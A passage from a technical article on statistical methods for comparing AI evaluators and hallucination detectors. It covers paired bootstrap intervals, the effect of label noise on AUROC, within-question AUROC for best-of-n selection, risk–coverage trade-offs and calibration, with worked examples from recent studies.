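In the example with ten outputs, the shares for the three correct outputs are 1, 1 and 0.14 for Evaluator 1 and 0.71 each for Evaluator 2. The differences are 0.29, 0.29 and −0.57. Their variance is 0.245, which divided by 3 gives 0.082. The square root of this is 0.29, the standard error that the correct outputs alone contribute to the difference in AUROC. With an error this large, the equal AUROCs are hardly evidence that the evaluators are equally good.

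A paired bootstrap is an alternative that also works for other statistics. It draws outputs from the dataset at random, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It then computes both evaluators' statistics on that dataset and records the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Using the same resampled outputs for both evaluators each time preserves the benefit of pairing.

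Detecting a small difference between evaluators takes a large dataset. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 positive and 652 negative cases for each evaluator. This assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and separate cases for each evaluator. Using the same cases for both would roughly halve the number if the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.5.

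### What the p-value beside rho tests

The p-value that software prints beside Spearman's rho tests whether the scores are unrelated to the labels, which for yes/no labels amounts to an AUROC of 0.5. It does not compare evaluators. On SWEbench-RE, VERA's rho has a p-value of 0.04, while ReCEval's rho of 0.06 would have one of about 0.53. The difference between their AUROCs would still not be significant, with a p-value of about 0.18 if r is 0.5.

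### Several outputs from the same question

Treating related outputs as independent makes standard errors too small. If a language model answers each of 200 questions five times, an evaluator that misinterprets a question may misjudge all five answers. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the same problem with judges that check several criteria for each item, where one mistake can affect many verdicts. They recommend resampling whole items instead of individual verdicts.

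Correlated outputs can carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. If outputs come in groups of k with a correlation of c within each group, the variance of their simple average is 1 + (k − 1)c times what it would be for independent outputs. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 1,000 answers give about the same precision as 333 independent ones. The exact factor for AUROC depends on how correct and incorrect answers are spread over the questions. Resampling whole questions accounts for this.

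### Intervals for AUPRC

AUPRC is harder to bootstrap than AUROC. A bootstrap sample contains some outputs several times, and duplicates of a correct output raise the precision measured at that output's rank. A random ranking of SWEbench-RE's 111 chains has an expected average precision of 0.22. Bootstrap samples from such rankings would average about 0.25, so a simple bootstrap interval is too high. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it is computed only from pairs of one correct and one incorrect output.

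The resampling scheme also matters more for AUPRC. Drawing from all outputs together lets prevalence vary from sample to sample, and AUPRC varies with it. Drawing correct and incorrect outputs separately keeps prevalence fixed, which makes sense if researchers chose the proportions themselves.

Some related statistics may be undefined in a small sample. The precision-recall-gain curve is a rescaled precision-recall curve that starts where recall equals prevalence. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, reports that the area under this curve is often undefined for small, imbalanced datasets. For Evaluator 1, for example, prevalence is 0.3, but the first correct output takes recall to 0.33, so the curve has no starting point.

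### An audit with five correct answers

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tests four hallucination detectors, which are evaluators that look for false answers, on two small language models compressed to run on phones and laptops. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without access to documents. Llama-3.2-3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B got 5.

The token-margin detector uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The lexical detector measures word overlap between the answer and five other answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures how widely those other answers vary in meaning, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether they contradict the original answer. The table gives AUROCs with 95% bootstrap intervals.

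| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

The intervals overlap heavily, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that no detector is clearly best on either model. On Qwen, the best and worst detectors differ by only 0.036 in AUROC. Only five of Qwen's answers are correct, so moving one of them past 35 of the 195 wrong answers in the ranking would close the gap.

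The intervals for Qwen are probably still too narrow. A bootstrap can only reuse the five correct answers it has, and the variance among five items is on average four fifths of the true variance. But checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare detectors that scored the same answers. Mittal and Mittal released the individual scores, so a paired test is possible.

They also report that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, with a Spearman's rho of −0.80. This claim seems too strong. Four detectors have only 24 possible orders, and four of those give a rho of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. The intervals are also wide enough that the two rankings could be mostly noise. Still, the audit gives no good reason to prefer the costlier detectors to lexical overlap on these questions.

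### Random labelling errors

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. Suppose instead that some are wrong, but the errors are unrelated to the evaluator's scores. Let a be the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of outputs labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. A pair of outputs with different labels then falls into one of four cases.

| The pair in reality | Share of pairs | Chance that the output labelled correct scores higher |
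| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels right | ab | A |
| Both labels wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |
| Both outputs correct | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Both outputs incorrect | (1 − a)b | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) × (A − ½)

The measured Somers' D is therefore the true D multiplied by a + b − 1. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the special case for balanced classes, where if labellers flip a share e of the labels at random, the measured AUROC is A × (1 − 2e) + e, with A the true AUROC.

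Wrong labels distort measured performance much more when one class is rare. The table shows the effect for an evaluator with a true AUROC of 0.80 when one label in ten is wrong.

| Correct outputs per 1,000 | a | b | Measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, 90 correct outputs and 90 incorrect ones are labelled "correct", so half of the apparent positives are false. AUROC does not depend on prevalence when labels are perfect, but it does when they are noisy.

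The other statistics fall too. In the row with 100 correct outputs, Spearman's rho falls from 0.31 to 0.19 if the scores have no ties. Even a perfect evaluator would get an AUROC of only 0.74 and an AUPRC of about 0.60.

Random label errors multiply every D by the same number, so on average they keep evaluators in the same order as long as a + b is greater than 1. They also shrink the gaps between evaluators. In the row with 100 correct outputs, a difference of 0.05 in AUROC becomes 0.024, which is much harder to distinguish from sampling error.

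Wrong labels lower the AUROC of good evaluators the most in absolute terms because these evaluators start furthest from 0.5. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, saw this in an early comparison of automatic and human labels. They had four sizes of OPT, an older open language model, answer 50 ambiguous reading-comprehension questions, then labelled the answers both by hand and with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 labels matched the human ones for 84% to 90% of the answers, depending on the OPT size. Labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, matched for 72% to 80%.

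When GPT-3.5's labels replaced the human labels, AUROC fell most for the best confidence measures. Ilia and Aziz explain that good measures give high confidence to some answers that GPT-3.5 wrongly marks as incorrect, which lowers their AUROC, while poor measures give those answers low confidence and so aren't penalized.

Their figures for the smallest model show how much a labeller that seems decent can lower the measured AUROC. GPT-3.5 labelled 32 answers correct, of which 27 were, and 18 incorrect, of which 15 were, so a + b − 1 is 0.68. If the errors were unrelated to the scores, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.77, and one of 0.60 as 0.57.

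In principle, reversing the calculation recovers the true AUROC from a measured one, but a and b are estimated from a sample of human labels and so have errors too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes this point about a simpler quantity, a model's average score from an imperfect judge, and builds intervals that include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Fifty labels are too few for correcting AUROC. With the counts above, a measured AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a true value of 0.87, but the 95% interval for a + b − 1 alone is consistent with true values from 0.78 to the maximum of 1.

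### Errors that depend on the scores

Labelling errors do more harm if they have the same cause as the scores. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long. A labeller marks all the incorrect answers as incorrect, along with the 25 correct answers that are long. An evaluator gives short answers a high score and long ones a low score. Length is unrelated to correctness in this example, so the evaluator's true AUROC is 0.50.

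All 25 answers labeled "correct" are short, while 50 of the 75 labeled "incorrect" are long. The useless evaluator's measured AUROC is therefore 50/75 + ½ × 25/75, or 0.83. An evaluator with a true AUROC of 0.80 whose scores don't depend on length would get only 0.70 from the same labels, so it would appear worse than the useless one.

ROUGE-L can produce this kind of error. Its usual form combines the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response with the share of the response's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the response "It is Paris" scores 0.50, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, the longer response counts as wrong. Many confidence measures also penalise length. For example, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it falls as the response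 gets longer.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters. They evaluated eight confidence measures on four question-answering datasets with four language models, using seven automatic methods to label the answers. Changing the labelling method changed the ranking of the confidence measures. Response length, used as a measure of uncertainty, was competitive under labels from word overlap or text similarity but came last under labels from a language model judge.

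To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with people. ROUGE-L and similar measures depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. The researchers therefore recommend using language-model judges after checking them against human labels for each new task.

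This does not rule out shared errors, because a judge and an evaluator may have the same biases. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model both to label answers and to score confidence in them. The AUROC could then be high mostly because the model agrees with itself.

### Choosing and averaging automatic labels

Because labelling methods disagree, researchers can also, deliberately or not, choose one that favours their measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 measures of uncertainty on question-answering datasets. For each measure, they found the labelling method that favoured it most and counted how often the measure ranked in the top three under that method. As a reference, they used the average result over several language-model judges.

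| Measure | Share of top-three places, reference | Share of top-three places, most favourable labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Lowest word probability | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Some of the disagreement came from software. Common implementations of two other overlap measures return zero if either text has fewer than four words (BLEU) or two words (ROUGE-2). Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so a perfect answer could count as wrong.

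Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately with labels from several judges, using different models, prompts and samples, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation between AUROCs was as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than ten added little. The halving follows from drawing the judges' results independently at random, since the average of four independent draws has half the standard deviation of one. It is not evidence that using four judges removes biases they share.

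Averaging AUROCs also doesn't reduce the pull towards 0.5, since it affects every value in the average. Taking a majority vote on each label first would reduce it. Suppose the classes are balanced and three judges each make independent errors on 10% of labels. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the average of the AUROCs computed from each judge's labels is 0.74. The majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time and gives an AUROC of 0.78. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

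Tasks with exact checks avoid many of these problems. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using programming problems with tests, and writing tasks whose rules software can verify. On the writing tasks, only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt ranked the uncertainty measures in an order similar to that of the exact check.

A labeller can also fail so badly that all evaluators look useless. Mittal and Mittal ran their four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and labelled the answers by their word overlap with multiple-choice options. AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.59. The labeller marked about 60% of the answers as correct, although small models usually get less than 30% right. Mittal and Mittal blame the labeller, which they estimate marked about half of the wrong answers as correct.

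The labeller's errors probably explain much of the failure, but perhaps not all of it. If the labeller marked every right answer and half of the wrong ones as correct, an apparent accuracy of 60% would mean a real accuracy of 20%, and a + b − 1 would be one third. Random errors of that size would reduce the detectors' AUROCs on trivia questions from 0.69–0.89 to 0.56–0.63. Most of the observed values are lower. Another possible cause is that models may repeat a popular misconception confidently and consistently, which would make these detectors fail even with perfect labels.

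### When people disagree

Human labels have errors too, and checking whether annotators agree does not catch all of them. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference can lead every annotator to give the same wrong label. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 trivia questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One question asked for a Canadian-born actor, presumably Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers included names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", which depends on when the question was written. Looking for disagreement between judges is therefore an easy way to find questions that need checking.

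Sometimes people disagree because more than one label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that merging several ratings into one label, as is usual, hides this. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible still has to pick one, and people and language models may pick differently. In an experiment, they had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The judge they selected with the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

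Annotator disagreement also limits the AUROC any evaluator can reach. Suppose a third of outputs are clearly correct, a third are clearly incorrect, and annotators split evenly over the rest. If one random annotator labels each output, an evaluator that ranks the three groups correctly, with ties inside each group, has an AUROC of 0.94. Dropping the disputed outputs would raise it to 1 only because the test would be easier.

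Annotators initially disagreed on only about 4% of items in CodeRQ-Bench's two new datasets, so this limit matters little there. For more subjective tasks, Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. Researchers can also use the share of annotators who called an output correct as a graded label, so disputed outputs need not count as fully correct or incorrect.

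## Rejecting answers, choosing among answers and setting a cut-off

An evaluator can do well on all four statistics and still be unsuitable for its intended use. Choosing the best of several answers to one question depends only on how the evaluator orders those answers. Rejecting doubtful answers depends on how many correct answers the evaluator rejects along with the wrong ones. How well a fixed cut-off works depends on the actual values of the scores, which none of the four statistics uses.

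### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the system returns the one the evaluator scores highest, so the evaluator only has to compare answers to the same question. When researchers pool the answers to many questions, the four statistics also depend on comparisons between answers to different questions.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the answers to the easy question are correct, and one of the answers to the hard question is correct. The evaluator scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0.

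| Pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer | Number | Points towards AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer easy, incorrect answer hard | 81 | 81 |
| Correct answer hard, incorrect answer easy | 1 | 0 |
| Both from the same question (tied) | 18 | 9 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Somers' D and Spearman's rho are both 0.80, and average precision is 0.86. But all the scores within each question are tied, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50 and the system has to pick an answer at random. It will be right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, the same as without an evaluator.

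An evaluator can also have a low pooled AUROC but choose well among answers to the same question. Suppose another evaluator scores the easy question's correct answers 0.2 and its incorrect one 0.1, and scores the hard question's correct answer 0.9 and its incorrect ones 0.8. Its pooled AUROC is only 0.19, but it always picks a correct answer to both questions.

The remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each question that has both correct and incorrect answers, then average the results. Zhou and colleagues call this the within-question AUROC. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar measure, within-question discrimination. It pools all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question instead of averaging over questions, so questions with an even mix of correct and incorrect answers count for more. A tied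 pair gets no credit in their formula, so the first evaluator above would score 0 instead of 0.50.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that connects the two kinds of AUROC:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. The within-question term weights all of these pairs equally. In the example, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.50 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, so the overall AUROC is again 0.90.

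With more questions, λ becomes tiny. With 50 copies of the easy question and 50 of the hard one, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs are within a question. If the evaluator learned to order the answers to each question perfectly, without getting any better at comparing answers to different questions, its pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.900 to 0.902, while best-of-10 accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%.

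If a dataset has only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no within-question comparisons. Li and colleagues generated one chain of reasoning per task for the two datasets they built for CodeRQ-Bench. VERA's results on these datasets are evidence that it can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning across tasks, but not that it can pick the best of several attempts at the same task.

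### How large the gap is in practice

Some published AUROCs seem to come almost entirely from differences between problems. Bulut estimated the difficulty of each problem without looking at the reasoning, and these estimates alone gave an AUROC of 0.873 for predicting which of 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 models would succeed. Bulut also rebuilt, as closely as possible, a published probe that predicts success from a model's internal state after four tokens (words or word fragments). The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

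Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They tested four measures of certainty, all computed from a model's next-token probabilities, on five models and three sets of maths and science questions. Every measure was better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than which answers to a given question are right. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the within-question AUROC was close to chance for all four measures.

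*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes the same problem with benchmarks in place of questions. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark yields an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting which models solve which tasks, even though this estimate can't rank tasks within a benchmark.

Other confidence scores do better when question difficulty is partly controlled for. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them, and compares correct and incorrect attempts only within a group. The confidence that models stated in words still had an average AUROC of 0.74, and two methods that draw on past attempts reached 0.78 and 0.79. This test is less strict than comparing answers to the same question, because questions solved by the same number of models can still differ in difficulty. I still think it is good evidence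 that confidence scores can reflect more than question difficulty.

Few studies compare the pooled AUROC directly with the results of selecting answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with calibration as the pooled measure. They had nine models answer questions from four benchmarks up to 30 times each, then chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each answer. The last column below shows the reduction in the number of answers needed to match the accuracy of an unweighted vote.

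| Source of confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of rating the answer 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated of the four methods helped least, while ranking the methods by within-question discrimination matched the order of how much they helped. Four methods is a small sample, but the reason is clear enough. A model's confidence can be well calibrated across questions even if it is the same for every answer to a given question, in which case it can't help choose among those answers.

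Differences between questions are useful for other decisions, such as how many answers to generate. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to choose that number, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the most common one, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%.

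### Why within-question AUROC is not quite enough

With two answers per question, within-question AUROC determines how well selection works. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability π. Both answers are correct with probability π², and exactly one is correct with probability 2π(1 − π). In the second case the evaluator picks the correct one with probability A, its AUROC on that question, so

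best-of-2 accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π) × A

With more answers, the shape of the ROC curve matters as well. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-n accuracy on a question depends only on π and the evaluator's ROC curve for that question. As n grows, only the start of the curve matters, because the winner comes from the very top of the ranking. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches

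s · π / (s · π + 1 − π)

The table shows how much this matters by applying Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated classifiers, which both have an AUROC of 0.80, to a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time.

| Answers to choose from | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

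The two are identical with two answers but differ widely with sixteen. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results with few answers don't predict results with many, and they find the same in experiments on maths questions.

The method of selection also matters. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five answers give the same wrong result and score 1 each, while the fifth is correct and scores 2. The within-question AUROC is 1 and best-of-5 selection picks the correct answer, but a weighted vote picks the wrong result by 4 to 2.

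Anyone who plans to select answers should therefore measure selection accuracy at the n they intend to use. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports best-of-n accuracy alongside AUROC, and also checks calibration on the selected answers alone. The calibration check is sensible because choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers that the evaluator overrates. When direct measurement is impractical, a benchmark can be a rough guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models (evaluators that developers also use in training), reports a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and their best-of-16 results on other tasks, though all the answers came from one language model.

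### Rejecting doubtful answers

Selective answering withholds low-scoring answers. Its usual measures are coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With "correct" as the positive class, risk is 1 minus precision. The risk–coverage curve therefore shows the same quantity as the precision-recall curve, flipped, but plots it against the share of all outputs accepted instead of the share of correct outputs accepted.

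The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. In the example with ten outputs, Evaluator 1 has an AURC of 0.49, Evaluator 2 has 0.66, and a random order would average 0.70. Like AUPRC, AURC depends on the share of correct outputs, so it is suitable only for comparing evaluators on the same answers.

Systems that answer different shares of the questions are harder to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all the questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to answer, since the second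 might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%.

Their solution is to compare risk at the same coverage. They compared TruthRL, a method that trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong, with simple cut-offs on the original model's confidence. With the best confidence score, about 85% of the answers that the cut-off withheld were wrong, while 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined would have been answered wrongly. TruthRL still had lower risk on average because it gave more correct answers, but it was no better at spotting wrong ones.

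### What an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 costs

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that current confidence scores are too weak to remove most errors without also rejecting too many correct answers. In the studies they review, AUROC is typically 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. They estimate the share of correct answers a system would lose by rejecting enough answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%.

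| AUROC | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | under 5% |

The first row comes from 25,000 simulated answers. Scores are skewed towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for wrong ones, with a lot of overlap. Yona and colleagues then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so the loss comes from the overlap rather than from poor calibration.

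The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including the ones the system declines to answer. If the system rejects 52% of its correct answers, it answers 36% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. With the same score distributions, the system would have to reject about 97% of its correct answers to get the error rate down to 5% of the answers given.

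These figures depend on the shape of the ROC curve as well as its area. Suppose again that 25% of answers are wrong, and that a user wants at most 5% errors among the answers given. Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier with good early retrieval could reach this target while keeping 54% of the correct answers. The one with poor early retrieval has the same AUROC of 0.80 but could not get below 7.7% errors at any cut-off. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and correct answers kept, because a single AUROC does not show how many correct answers are lost at a user's chosen operating point.

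Reports that rejection raises accuracy also need to state coverage. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, trained detectors to predict whether a language model's yes/no verdicts on legal cases were correct, with AUROCs mostly above 0.85. On Indian cases, Llama-8b was right 54.84% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.85% when the system reversed the verdicts the detector flagged as wrong, and to 84.52% when it withheld them.

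If both improvements come from the same detector, we can calculate the coverage k, the share of verdicts the system kept. Reversing the withheld verdicts makes the wrong ones right and the right ones wrong, so the overall accuracies before and after reversal add up to 2 × 0.8452k + (1 − k). Setting this equal to 0.5484 + 0.7485 gives k = 0.43. The system would then have answered fewer than half of the cases, and about a third of the verdicts it withheld would have been correct. The 84.52% figure alone does not show this low coverage, which may be acceptable if lawyers review the remaining cases.

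### Fixed cut-offs and the scale of the scores

All four statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring or halving positive scores, doesn't change them. It can change which answers pass a fixed cut-off, as a small version of the first section's example shows.

| Scores | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
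| Original | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60 | 1 | 50% |
| Squared | 0.81, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.36 | 1 | 100% |
| Halved | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.30 | 1 | 50% |

Somers' D and AUPRC are also 1 in every row, and rho is 0.89, but every answer passes with the original scores and none passes with the halved ones.

This is a reason for caution about the 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms that Li and colleagues counted with a midpoint cut-off in CodeRQ-Bench. They had GPT-5.2 explain each mismatch and sorted the explanations into five kinds of limitation. The limitation specific to SocREval is that it grades reasoning against its own answer, and 97.3% of the mismatches of this kind are missed errors. The limitation specific to ReCEval is that its language-inference model handles code badly, and 91.0% of the mismatches of this kind are false alarms.

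Those diagnoses may be right, but the same pattern would appear if SocREval's scores tended to lie above the midpoint and ReCEval's below it. ReCEval scores a chain by its weakest step, which pulls its scores down. One could separate the two explanations by choosing each evaluator's cut-off on some labelled chains and counting the mismatches on the others, because errors that remain at a well-chosen cut-off reflect poor ordering.

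A good AUROC guarantees that a useful cut-off exists but doesn't show where it is. CaSE, the third evaluator, has an AUROC of 0.677 on DebugBench-RE, so at some cut-off, not necessarily the midpoint, its true positive rate must exceed its false positive rate by more than 0.19. If the gap never exceeded 0.19, the area under the ROC curve could be at most 1 − 0.81²/2, or 0.672.

### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration makes cut-offs meaningful. For example, if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the system should accept answers with a score above 0.9. The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, is calculated by grouping answers by score and averaging the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct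 answers, weighted by group size.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Yona and colleagues point out that if 60% of answers are correct, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. In the table above, the halved scores have an AUROC of 1 but are badly calibrated.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports both, along with error rates at a cut-off of 0.5. Decision models return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Liu and colleagues tested five decision models and the generative model gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination, with "hallucinated" as the positive class.

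The decision model pplx and gpt-6-sol had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, at finding claims that conflict with a source text or lack support in it, but their errors were very different.

| | False positive rate | Share of hallucinations missed | Share of flagged responses that are hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pplx | 3.2% | 31.5% | 92% |
| gpt-6-sol | 28.8% | 5.9% | 64% |

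The last column is calculated from the error rates and the 943 hallucinated responses among the 2,675. As with the two judges of safety violations in the first section, we can't tell from one cut-off whether some models order the responses better than others or the models only differ in strictness. This is a good reason to report AUROC alongside the two error rates.

Liu and colleagues calculated a second AUROC, for how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Averaged over the five types, it was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the decision models. One judge, gpt-6-sol, was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A user who trusted all of them and checked only the rest would therefore catch fewer than a third of its errors.

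With enough labelled outputs, one can repair calibration by fitting an increasing function that turns scores into observed frequencies. The function keeps the scores in the same order, apart from any new ties, so it can't improve a weak AUROC. The calibration also holds only for the mix of outputs used to fit it. Suppose scores are calibrated on a set where half of the answers are correct, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is correct. In a set where only one answer in ten is correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each distributed as before, the same score means odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31.

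Even on a fixed mix, one cut-off can produce different error rates for easy and hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers and found that they accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, while the share of incorrect answers they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty. A cut-off that looks acceptable on average may therefore reject many of the correct answers to hard questions, so both error rates are worth reporting by difficulty.

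If the purpose is to send the most doubtful items to a second judge, the cut-off can be a share of items instead of a score. Liu and colleagues did this because a common confidence cut-off would have sent very different shares for different models. For three of the five types of hallucination, sending the 20% to 30% of items on which the best decision model was least confident raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The confidence score must rank the judge's errors low, but it need not be calibrated. For contradictions within a response, where confidence was a less reliable guide to errors, sending no items worked best.
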